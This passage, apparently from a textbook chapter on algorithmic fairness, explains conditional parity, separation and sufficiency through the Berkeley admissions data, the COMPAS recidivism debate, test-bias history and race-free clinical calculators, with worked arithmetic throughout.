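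| All women | 250 of 650 | 250 of 650 |

In the second version, machismatics admits 50 too few women and social warfare 50 too many, so the corrected count again shows no bias. The overall rates are also the same in both versions, so only the departmental figures distinguish them.

### From one case to a criterion

Berkeley's figures suggest a general rule: allow a difference between groups if it arises from a variable that may legitimately affect the decision, and object to whatever remains. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013), in *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, gave this idea a formula. They split the gap between two groups into an "explainable" part and a remainder. For admissions, the explainable part is

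Σₑ P*(admitted | e) · [P(e | men) − P(e | women)]

The sum runs over the departments e. The term in square brackets is the share of men who applied to department e minus the share of women who did. P* is the simple average of the men's and women's admission rates there. This average gives the sexes equal weight, so a department that treats women badly doesn't look harder to enter merely because most of its applicants are women.

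For the six large departments, the explainable part is 17.8 points and the actual gap is 14.2 points, so the remainder is 3.6 points in favour of women. For the equal-treatment version of the imaginary university, the explainable part is 7 points, which is the whole gap.

Earlier methods had tried to remove the entire gap from a classifier's decisions. Kamiran and colleagues objected that this would create discrimination in the other direction. At the imaginary university, equalizing men's and women's overall admission rates with the same total number of places would mean admitting about 21 more women than equal treatment within departments would. Kamiran and colleagues instead altered the training data separately at each level of the explanatory variable, to remove only the part of the gap that the variable did not explain.

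A bank accused of racial discrimination could use the same reasoning, replying that applicants with the same income, savings and history of defaults had the same chance of a loan whatever their race. But this defence gets weaker as the list of variables grows, because enough variables that correlate with group can together reveal which group a person belongs to. If a yes-or-no variable is true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the groups are the same size, someone who guesses a person's group from it will be right 60% of the time. With 20 such variables, unrelated to one another within each group, the best guess is right 81% of the time, and with 100 it is right 98% of the time. People who match on all 100 then nearly always belong to the same group, so there is almost nobody to compare across groups, and a flexible model could treat the groups very differently while still satisfying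 conditional parity.

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) defined conditional statistical parity for decisions about detaining defendants before trial. It requires courts to detain equal proportions of each racial group among defendants who match on a "limited set" of legitimate factors. If the only legitimate factor is the number of prior convictions, courts must detain equal proportions of Black and white defendants who have the same number.

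In the same year, Ritov and colleagues showed that several fairness criteria have this form and differ only in what they hold fixed. Unconditional parity holds nothing fixed, separation holds the outcome fixed, and "equal opportunity" holds only the favourable outcome fixed. For a lender, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. Sufficiency also has this form if the outcome and the score swap roles, so that outcomes are compared across groups among people with the same score.

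Ritov and colleagues give the example of cannabis in Washington State, where an African American adult was 2.8 times as likely as a white adult to face a misdemeanour charge. They argue that this ratio is not enough to show that the police targeted African Americans, since cannabis use might also differ between the groups. If the police charged every user and nobody else, the charges would satisfy separation, but they would violate unconditional parity whenever the groups' rates of use differed.

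They also proved that if a score satisfies the strict form of conditional parity, which compares whole distributions, so does anything computed from the score alone. A lender whose scores pass this check therefore doesn't need to check approvals at every possible cutoff. Equal averages don't guarantee this, as the clinic with the 30% cutoff showed.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Exact parity almost never holds in real data, so an auditor needs a measure of how far a set of decisions departs from it. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed one called conditional demographic disparity. At each level of the permitted variable, one takes the group's share of the people rejected and subtracts its share of the people accepted. The measure is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of people at each level:

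CDD = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) · (share of rejectedᵢ − share of acceptedᵢ)

A positive result means that the group makes up more of the rejections than of the acceptances. Applied to women in the six Berkeley departments, it gives these figures:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women among rejected | Women among admitted | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 | 89 of 108 | 5.7% | 14.8% | −0.09 |
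| B | 353 of 560 | 17 of 25 | 3.7% | 4.6% | −0.01 |
| C | 120 of 325 | 202 of 593 | 65.6% | 62.7% | +0.03 |
| D | 138 of 417 | 131 of 375 | 46.7% | 48.7% | −0.02 |
| E | 53 of 191 | 94 of 393 | 68.4% | 63.9% | +0.04 |
| F | 22 of 373 | 24 of 341 | 47.5% | 52.2% | −0.05 |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 | 557 of 1,835 | 46.1% | 31.7% | +0.14 |

The disparity ignoring department is 0.14. The weighted average of the departmental disparities is −0.02, so conditioning on department leaves only a small disparity in the opposite direction.

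The average can mislead, as Bickel and colleagues described. In the opposite-biases version of their imaginary university, the disparity is +0.33 in machismatics and −0.38 in social warfare. Because the two departments are the same size, the average is −0.02, the same as at Berkeley, even though social warfare rejects every man who applies.

The size of a disparity is also hard to interpret, because it compares the make-up of the rejected and accepted groups rather than chances of admission. Women's admission rate was 5 percentage points higher than men's in department B and only 1 point higher in department F, but the disparity is about five times as large in F. Only 25 women applied to B, too few to make up much of either group, while F admitted so few people that a small difference in rates considerably changed the make-up of those admitted.

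Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, included the measure in SageMaker Clarify, a tool for checking data and models for bias. The user picks a "group variable", AWS's term for the column, such as department, that divides people into subgroups. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)* uses the Berkeley figures as its example but wrongly says that women had higher acceptance rates than men in the departments with lower acceptance rates. Women's largest advantage was in department A, one of the two easiest to enter, and they had the higher rate in only half of the harder departments. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity in Predicted Labels (CDDPL)* describes a second version, which uses a model's predictions instead of past decisions. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 June 2026 and plans no new features for it.

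IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, has a function with the same name, *conditional_demographic_disparity*, but it averages disparities across the protected groups and has no input for a permitted variable. With two groups, one group's disparity is the negative of the other's, so if the groups are the same size, the result is zero however unequal the decisions are. For the six Berkeley departments, the function gives −0.03, which is close to the correct −0.02 only by coincidence. An auditor who relied on the name could easily mistake the result for evidence of conditional parity.

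### Permitted variables with many values

Berkeley already had enough departments to make testing each one for bias difficult. Some had so few women applicants that even a large bias would have been hard to distinguish from chance. Testing many departments also raised the risk of false alarms. In the department with the strongest bias against women, a result that extreme would occur by chance 69 times in 100,000. But Bickel and colleagues examined 85 departments, and the probability that at least one would look that biased by chance was about 6%.

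The difficulty grows quickly with more variables. Ten income bands, ten bands of credit history and five loan types make 500 combinations, many of which may contain no one from the smaller group. If income is recorded to the dollar, almost no one shares a combination with anyone else.

Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, propose two ways of training a model despite this. They begin with an invented lender whose decisions are the opposite of Berkeley's, with equal rates overall and unequal rates at every level:

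| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The lender could correct its decisions separately at each income level if there were only three, but with hundreds it would have too little data to do so. It could instead use income as the only input, which guarantees conditional parity given income but ignores everything else that predicts repayment.

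Ghassemi and colleagues instead train a single model on all the data and penalise it for conditional disparity. The model minimises

average prediction error + λ × conditional disparity

A larger λ puts more weight on parity and usually makes the predictions less accurate. To measure disparity at one income level, Ghassemi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change to one group's scores that would make their distribution match the other group's. For example, if half the men at some level score 0.6 and half 0.8, and half the women score 0.5 and half 0.7, the distance is 0.1. The measure comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Unlike a comparison of averages, it also reflects differences in spread.

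Their first method, FairLeap, averages these distances over the levels. The user can weight the levels equally, by how many people they contain, or so that the larger group doesn't dominate.

The second method, FairBiT, compares income and scores together. It matches people in one group with people in the other, and weights income differences so heavily that it makes as few matches across income levels as possible. If the groups have different income distributions, some of these matches are unavoidable. In the example, 60% of the women have high incomes but only 10% of the men do, so some high-income women have to be matched with men who earn less. FairBiT then penalises score differences between people with different incomes, even though conditional parity allows those differences.

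Ghassemi and colleagues tested both methods on four standard datasets, covering income, drug use, law school and crime in American communities. They compared them with several existing methods, using small neural networks and averaging the results over ten runs. Under FairBiT's measure of disparity, FairBiT gave some of the best combinations of accuracy and parity on every dataset, and the equal-weight version of FairLeap did the same under its own measure. These comparisons somewhat favour each method, because its models were trained to reduce the measure used to test them, but both also did well under the other's measure. Using only the permitted variables gave full conditional parity but much worse predictions. The strongest earlier method for many-valued variables did well on the law school data under one of the measures but fell short of the best combinations on the other three datasets.

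Both methods require data on people's groups during training but not when the model scores a new applicant. They reduce the problem of sparse data but don't remove it. Ghassemi and colleagues assume that the permitted variable has separate levels, each with several people, so a lender using exact income would still have to divide it into bands. Because a penalty only discourages disparity, some may remain.

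### Who chooses the permitted variables

These formulas work for any choice of permitted variables, so they don't determine whether department should be one of them. A department's admission rate depends on how many places the university gives it. At the imaginary university, machismatics has 300 places and social warfare has 200, although each receives 600 applications. If both had 250 places and treated the sexes alike, 41.7% of both men and women would get in. The 7-point gap therefore depends on how the university divides its places, which conditional parity given department treats as fixed.

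There may be good reasons for the division, or the university may undervalue subjects that women study. Bickel and colleagues wrote that the less mathematical departments at Berkeley were harder to enter partly because their students took longer to finish, which left less room for new ones. They suggested that one possible cause was the higher proportion of women, who might face less pressure to finish and have worse job prospects if they did. So the departments' admission rates, which seemed to explain the sex difference, may have depended partly on how many of their students were women.

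In the causal terms of the previous section, department is a mediator between sex and admission. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) raises the same difficulty with caste and education, where controlling for education "launders discrimination or removes it" depending on whether caste affects education.

A defender of conditional parity can reply that it helps identify who is responsible for a disparity. Bickel and colleagues argued that reducing prejudicial treatment requires first locating it accurately. An admissions committee can't undo years of schooling that discouraged girls from mathematics, but a university can move places between departments and press schools to prepare girls better. Bickel and colleagues also pointed out that federal agencies, relying on the overall figures, might have felt justified in withholding research funds from Berkeley. Withholding them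 would have hurt women students as well as men, including those in the physical and biological sciences.

This reply is a convincing defence of the departments but a weaker one of the university, which controls more of what the comparison holds fixed. So whether department should be a permitted variable depends partly on whose conduct is in question.

Defenders can add that unconditional parity also involves a choice about which variables to permit, since it permits none. Conditional parity at least makes that choice explicit. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell meant their measure as evidence for courts, and left judges to decide whether a disparity was justified.

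An explicit choice of what to hold fixed can still be abused. The lender in the income example could report a gap of zero or 20 points, depending on whether it held income fixed. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, warn of this kind of manipulation and recommend leaving the choice to experts in the field or legal officers. Huang and Hooker want insurers to test their prices against a list of legitimate factors fixed in advance. They note that New York's insurance regulator lets insurers decide whether to include control variables. A fixed list prevents an insurer from choosing variables after seeing the results, though someone still has to justify what is on it.

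Boonen and colleagues propose that a permitted variable must reflect genuine differences in risk, consistently across groups, and must not act as a proxy for group. These two conditions can conflict. In the earlier worked example, hypertension meets the first condition but is also correlated with group. Excluding every variable correlated with group would rule out hypertension even though it is a real cause of illness, but allowing any such variable that predicts the outcome would let in many that reflect past discrimination.

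Two other papers from 2026 treat the choice of control variables as a moral or legal one. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* extends conditional parity to decisions with more than two possible results, such as credit tiers, but calls the legitimacy of the control variables "itself a normative determination". It compares that determination to the one a European court makes when an employer or lender tries to justify a rule that disadvantages a protected group.

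*Who Should Be Generated?* raises the problem for fictional characters. In its experiment, six language models were each asked 30 times to invent a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual American chief executives and 49.8% of American residents. Using the 33.0% figure as the standard is like holding department fixed at Berkeley, because it accepts whatever determined who entered the occupation, including any discrimination. The paper accepts that standard if the purpose is to simulate the existing workforce. For other characters, it argues for the population share, on the grounds that an accurate record of who holds a job doesn't show who ought to represent it in fiction.

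## Recidivism scores: conditioning on the outcome or on the score

The Berkeley figures recorded who got in, but not how well each applicant would have done. When the records include the outcome, one can also compare people with the same outcome (separation) or people with the same score (sufficiency). In 2016 these comparisons led to opposite conclusions about the fairness of COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will be arrested again. Psychologists who studied educational tests had encountered the same conflict about 45 years earlier.

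### Test scores and college grades

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American psychologists began to ask how to tell whether a test discriminated. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first mathematical answer. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for a group if it made "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for that group's members. The definition is often dated to Cleary (1968), a journal article also titled *Test Bias*.

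To apply the rule, one fits a single line that predicts college grades from test scores for all students. The test is biased against Black students if they regularly earn better grades than the line predicts, and biased in their favour if they regularly earn worse ones. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three racially integrated colleges. At the two in the east, the lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly. At the one in the southwest they did, but the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) reports that later and larger studies also found this overprediction.

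Critics thought that Cleary's rule served colleges better than applicants. Cole pointed out in *Bias in Selection* that it penalises groups whose performance is hard to predict. A college that can't tell a group's strong applicants from its weak ones has to predict something close to the group's average for all of them. If that average is below the cutoff, the college rejects almost everyone in the group, including the people who would have done well. Cole proposed that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of admission in every group. Computer scientists proposed this again in 2016 as "equality of opportunity". Robert Thorndike had suggested in 1971 that a college should admit each group in proportion to the share of it that would succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their admission rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80.

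These rules are hard to compare as stated. Also in 1971, Richard Darlington rewrote Cleary's and Thorndike's as statements about three correlations, those between group, test score and "criterion", which is the performance that the test should predict. He added two rules of his own. Suppose that group has a correlation of 0.3 with college grades and that the test has a correlation of 0.6 with them. Each rule then requires a different correlation between the test and group:

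| Rule | Required correlation of test with group | Value | Gap in test scores | Closest modern criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | (group with grades) / (test with grades) | 0.50 | 1.00 SD | Sufficiency |
| Thorndike's | group with grades | 0.30 | 0.60 SD | None |
| Equal scores at equal grades | (group with grades) × (test with grades) | 0.18 | 0.36 SD | Separation |
| No correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unconditional parity |

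The fourth column gives the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations (SD), assuming the groups are the same size. A correlation of r then corresponds to a gap of 2r SD, so the groups' average grades differ by 0.6 SD.

Cleary's rule requires the largest gap in test scores because the test predicts grades imperfectly. Students who score one standard deviation above average earn grades that are, on average, only 0.6 standard deviations above average. The gap in scores must therefore be a full standard deviation to predict the real gap in grades. With a smaller gap, the common line predicts grades that are too high for the group with lower grades and too low for the other. If test scores were uncorrelated with group, these errors would be 0.3 standard deviations in each direction.

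We can reverse the argument by predicting test scores from grades. Students whose grades are one standard deviation above the mean average only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean on the test. The gap of 0.6 standard deviations in grades therefore accounts for a gap of only 0.36 in test scores. If the gap in test scores is larger than that, students with the same grades have different average test scores in different groups.

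The rules differ more when the test predicts grades less accurately. If the test's correlation with grades were 0.4, Cleary's rule would require a correlation of 0.75 between score and group, and equal scores at equal grades would require 0.12. A test whose correlation with grades is below 0.3 can't satisfy Cleary's rule, because its correlation with group would have to exceed 1. For a perfect test, every rule except "no correlation" requires a correlation of 0.3 with group.

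Hutchinson and Mitchell, in their account of Darlington, mistakenly say that only the rule of equal scores at equal grades makes prediction errors uncorrelated with group. Cleary's rule is the one with that property. With both variables in standard units, the covariance between group and the errors is 0.3 − 0.6 × (correlation of test with group). This is zero when that correlation is 0.5, as under Cleary's rule, but 0.19 when it is 0.18, as under the rule of equal scores at equal grades.

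Hutchinson and Mitchell also caution that the match with modern criteria is exact only if the variables have a joint normal distribution, which is impossible when one of them, such as group, has only two values. The match still holds if test scores and grades are jointly normal within each group and their spreads and correlation are the same in both groups.

Darlington recommended none of the four rules. He thought a college should first decide how much it valued admitting members of a particular group, for example by treating their grades as equivalent to slightly higher grades from anyone else. It should then choose the applicants with the best predicted grades after this adjustment. Research on mathematical definitions of test fairness nearly stopped after 1976, with no agreement on which one to use.

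The US Employment Service nevertheless put unconditional parity into practice. From 1981 it converted each job applicant's test score into a percentile within the applicant's own ethnic group, which gave every group the same distribution of scores. Congress banned this practice, known as race-norming, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

### ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's reply

The company Northpointe developed the software COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they were booked into jail, and COMPAS turned their answers into risk scores from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and checked who was arrested again within two years.

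ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the following counts. "Higher risk" means a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labelled medium or high.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, lower risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, lower risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
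| Prevalence: share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share at higher risk among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share at lower risk among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value: share with a new arrest among those at higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. In the terms of the test debate, ProPublica held the outcome fixed and compared scores across groups.

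Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion and defended the score with its predictive values, which condition on the score. Of the people labelled higher risk, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so the label meant roughly the same for both groups. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) confirmed that Black and white defendants had similar rates of new arrests at each score from 1 to 10. Sufficiency therefore held approximately for race, but not for sex. ProPublica found that 61% of the men labelled high risk had a new arrest, compared with 48% of the women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

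Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had set the cutoff too low by counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that a higher cutoff made the disparity worse. If only scores of 8 or more counted as higher risk, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

Another of ProPublica's answers was wrong. It cited the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a higher-risk score among people with a new arrest divided by the same chance among people without one. This ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica inferred that white defendants with a higher-risk score were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with one, but its own table shows the opposite, with rates of 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. To get the odds of a new arrest among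 people with higher-risk scores, the likelihood ratio has to be multiplied by the odds among all defendants in the group. Those odds were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so the results are 1.70 and 1.45, or 63% and 59%. The score separated reoffenders from others less sharply among Black defendants, but their higher overall rate of new arrests outweighed this difference.

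A flaw in ProPublica's data also affects the predictive values. When ProPublica could not follow people for two full years, it dropped those with no new arrest but kept those with one. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the overall share with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. The increase hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, but it does affect the predictive values. If 36.2% of defendants had a new arrest and the error rates stayed the same, about 52% of all defendants rated higher risk would have a new arrest, instead of the 61% in ProPublica's data.

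### Adjusting for age and criminal record

Black and white defendants differed in age and criminal record, so a difference in error rates doesn't show that race affects the score. ProPublica therefore fitted a logistic regression to predict who received a higher-risk score. The regression included race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person had a new arrest within two years. It tests whether people of different races receive the same scores when they have the same outcome and match on some of the other predictors.

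The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, an odds ratio of 1.61 compared with white defendants. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. That figure is for a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new arrest, whose predicted chance of a higher-risk score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. With five prior offences, the same man's predicted chances are 45% and 57%, so he is only about 26% more likely to get a higher score if he is Black. ProPublica's figure is therefore too high for many other defendants.

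Chouldechova did a similar analysis using only people who had no new arrest. With race alone in the model, the odds that a Black defendant had a higher-risk score were about 2.6 times those of a white defendant. After adding age, sex, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a misdemeanour, the odds ratio fell to 1.72. Non-collapsibility alone would have moved the ratio further from 1, so the fall comes from differences between the groups in the added variables. Chouldechova also found that the gap in false positive rates persisted among people with similar numbers of prior offences, even those with a short record and a misdemeanour charge.

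The COMPAS score used questionnaire answers that neither regression included. If some of those answers correlated with race, scores would differ by race among people who matched on the recorded variables. A ratio of 1.72 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that COMPAS treated two otherwise identical people differently. The adjusted ratio shows that conditional parity failed when only the recorded variables were permitted, but parity might hold with a longer list.

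The estimated effect of race also depends on how the control variables are modeled. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula. They found that the score did not appear to depend linearly on age, although Northpointe had said it did. After they subtracted a nonlinear age component, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race. They argued that ProPublica had found an effect of race because it had assumed a linear relationship with age.

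To see how this can happen, suppose a score depends only on age. Everyone aged 20 scores 8, everyone aged 40 scores 3 and everyone aged 60 scores 2.

| | Aged 20 (score 8) | Aged 40 (score 3) | Aged 60 (score 2) | Average age | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40 | 4.6 |
| Group B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 40 | 3.8 |

People of the same age have the same score whatever their group. But in a regression with a linear age term, group A scores 0.8 points higher "after adjusting for age". Both groups have an average age of 40, so the linear term can't explain any of the gap between their average scores (4.6 and 3.8), and all of it appears as a group effect. Giving each age its own term would reduce the group effect to zero.

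Rudin and colleagues' objection doesn't quite fit ProPublica's regression, which grouped defendants by age (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) instead of assuming a straight-line effect. It fits Chouldechova's analysis better, which uses a single straight-line term for age. Age bands can still mislead, because ProPublica's model treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If the score falls with age between 25 and 45, and the Black defendants in that band were younger on average, part of the effect of age would look like an effect of race.

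Northpointe had already complained more broadly that ProPublica's regression was misspecified. ProPublica replied that the model was meant to look for a link between race and high scores that age, sex and criminal history could not explain, not to predict reoffending. This reply does not answer the point about age, because a poorly specified age term leaves part of age's effect unexplained. It is uncertain how much of the 1.61 or the 1.72 comes from this. Rudin and colleagues had to guess at the age component, and showed only that the score need not depend on race.

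None of this affects the raw error rates, which don't come from a regression. But Rudin and colleagues also found that a model based only on age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. Unequal error rates therefore don't prove that a score uses race, or anything else besides age.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the disparity in error rates follows from equal predictive values whenever one group has more new arrests than the other. The proof only requires counting people. Let p be the prevalence, PPV the predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. In a group of N people:

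- pN people reoffend, and the score correctly puts pN × (1 − FNR) of them at higher risk.
- These make up a share PPV of everyone at higher risk, so the number wrongly at higher risk is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
- Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates can be equal only if the prevalence is equal. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, both with a predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 35%:

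| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffend and at higher risk | 325 | 260 |
| Everyone at higher risk | 542 | 433 |
| Wrongly at higher risk | 217 | 173 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The group with more reoffenders has more people wrongly at higher risk, and fewer non-reoffenders to divide them among.

There are several ways to close the gap of 14 percentage points in false positive rates, but each makes something else unequal. Raising the cutoff for the 50% group could reduce its false positive rate to 29%. If the predictive value stayed at 60%, the false negative rate would have to rise to 57%, so the score would identify only 217 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 325. Alternatively, a score could have a false positive rate of 29% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups. People labeled higher risk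 would then have a 69% chance of reoffending in the 50% group and a 60% chance in the other.

In Broward County, if Black defendants had had the same predictive value and false negative rate as white defendants, their higher prevalence alone would have given them a false positive rate of 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants. Their actual rate was 45%. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while giving Black defendants the predictive value of white defendants would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%.

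This explains the disparity but doesn't show that it is harmless. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives everyone rated higher risk a longer sentence. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the extra time were a year, then at the Broward rates Black non-reoffenders would get an average of 2.6 more months than white non-reoffenders. Black reoffenders would also get an average of about 2.4 more months than white reoffenders, because of the difference in false negative rates. When Chouldechova applied similar rules to the Broward defendants, using sentence lengths from Pennsylvania's guidelines, Black defendants received longer average sentences at every level of charge except the most serious, where there were too few cases to tell.

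These sentences were hypothetical, and the harm depends on what a high score leads to. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help in avoiding another offence. Someone with a false positive then gets help they didn't need, while someone with a false negative misses help they needed.

### When the criteria are compatible

Separation, sufficiency and unconditional parity conflict in pairs, and the exceptions differ:

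| Pair of criteria | Both can hold only if |
|---|---|
| Separation and sufficiency | Prevalence is equal, or the score predicts perfectly |
| Separation and unconditional parity | Prevalence is equal, or the score is unrelated to the outcome |
| Sufficiency and unconditional parity | Prevalence is equal |

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a result for risk scores that corresponds to Chouldechova's for yes-or-no classifications. If groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, a score calibrated within each group can't have equal averages across groups both among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* presents both results.

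Calibration and equal predictive values are closely related but not the same. The Stanford text treats equal predictive values as a consequence of calibration at any cutoff, whereas Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can fail to have them. Suppose everyone above a cutoff has a risk of either 50% or 70%, and the score gives each person's risk correctly. If 80% of those above the cutoff in group A have the higher risk, but only 20% in group B do, the predictive values are 66% and 54%. A small difference, such as 63% versus 59%, is therefore compatible with a score that means the same in both groups.

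Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, studied separation and unconditional parity. The conflict between them follows from a formula for the share of a group that a classifier selects:

share selected = FPR + p × (1 − FNR − FPR)

If the error rates are the same in both groups, the shares can match only if p is also the same or the bracket is zero. If the bracket is zero, the classifier selects people with and without the outcome at the same rate, so it is no better than random selection.

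Bargh and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that selects mortgage applications for closer review. In their example, 10% of younger applicants and 33% of older ones would repay on time. If the bank selected 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, it would select 26% of the younger applicants and 40% of the older ones. It could instead select 30% of both groups with equal error rates, but only by selecting 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't. Bargh and colleagues conclude that regulators should check whether prevalence differs between groups before relying on unconditional parity.

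If two groups differ in prevalence, a score can't satisfy both sufficiency and unconditional parity, even if it predicts perfectly. A group's prevalence is the average of the outcome rates at each score, weighted by the share of the group with that score. Sufficiency makes the outcome rates the same in both groups, and unconditional parity makes the weights the same, so together they require equal prevalence.

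Holding other variables fixed changes the relevant prevalence. Chouldechova points out that any of these criteria can be applied among people who share the same values of some other predictors, and that the theorems still hold within each class. If group adds no information about the outcome once those predictors are known, all groups in a class have the same prevalence and the conflict disappears. It returns when one pools the classes, as in the first hypertension example, where the risks were correct for everyone but the overall error rates were unequal.

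Prevalence here also means recorded prevalence. Defendants count as reoffenders if the police arrest them again, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites national figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Suppose that 60% of both groups in the table above actually reoffended, but police caught five sixths of the reoffenders in one group and two thirds in the other. The recorded rates would be 50% and 40%. A score that predicted arrests accurately would then rate one group as riskier even though both reoffended at the same rate, and we could not detect this from its calibration or error rates.

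### What parity would cost in Broward County

Chouldechova left unconditional parity aside because it is hard to justify when predicting reoffending. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, whose definition of conditional parity appears in the previous section, estimated what would be lost by requiring unconditional parity. They used the Broward data to predict each defendant's chance of committing a violent crime, then compared rules that would each detain 30% of defendants.

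If the only aim is to prevent violent crime, the best rule is to detain everyone above a single cutoff. Unconditional parity needs a different cutoff for each race, and conditional parity given the number of prior convictions needs cutoffs that vary with both race and convictions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also considered equal false positive rates, which are half of what separation requires. They compared each rule with the single cutoff:

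| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees below the single cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Conditional parity, prior convictions permitted | 4% | 10% |

Every rule detains the same number of people, so detaining a low-risk defendant means releasing someone with a higher estimated risk. Conditional parity increases violent crime less than half as much as unconditional parity does, because it allows racial differences in detention that come from differences in prior convictions.

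Permitting prior convictions reduces the loss in crime prevention, but that doesn't show they should be permitted. Convictions depend partly on where police look for crime, so permitting them may preserve an earlier inequality, as conditioning on department may have done at Berkeley. The estimates also depend on recorded violent crime. If police are more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, the single cutoff is less effective at preventing crime than it appears, and parity reduces crime prevention by less than estimated.

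These harms would fall on different people. According to Stanford MS&E 125, equalizing detention rates means releasing some people correctly scored as high-risk, and any new crimes they commit harm third parties. Under the single cutoff, more of the harm falls on Black defendants who are jailed while awaiting trial but would have committed no violent crime.

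## Two clinical calculators that replaced race with clinical variables

Some medical calculators have used race as an input alongside age and weight. Developers rebuilt two of them without it, in 2021 and 2022. One estimates a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean, and the other estimates a feverish baby's risk of a urinary tract infection. Both new versions use clinical variables in place of race and are about as accurate as the old ones. This similar accuracy doesn't show that race had added no information to the clinical variables, although there were other reasons to remove it.

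### The birth calculator

A woman who has had a caesarean can often choose between scheduling another one and attempting labour. Doctors used to quote every patient the same range of success rates, 60 to 90%. In 2007 the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units (MFMU) Network, a group of American hospitals with federal funding, published a more individual estimate. *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* fitted a logistic regression to the records of 7,660 women who had attempted labour at 19 academic centres. The log odds of a vaginal birth are:

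3.766 − 0.039 × age − 0.060 × BMI − 0.671 × Black − 0.680 × Hispanic + 0.888 × any earlier vaginal birth + 1.003 × vaginal birth since the caesarean − 0.632 × recurring reason

BMI is body mass index before pregnancy. Each term after it is 1 if it applies and 0 if not. A "recurring reason" is a cause of the first caesarean that could arise again, such as labour that stopped progressing. A baby in the breech position doesn't count.

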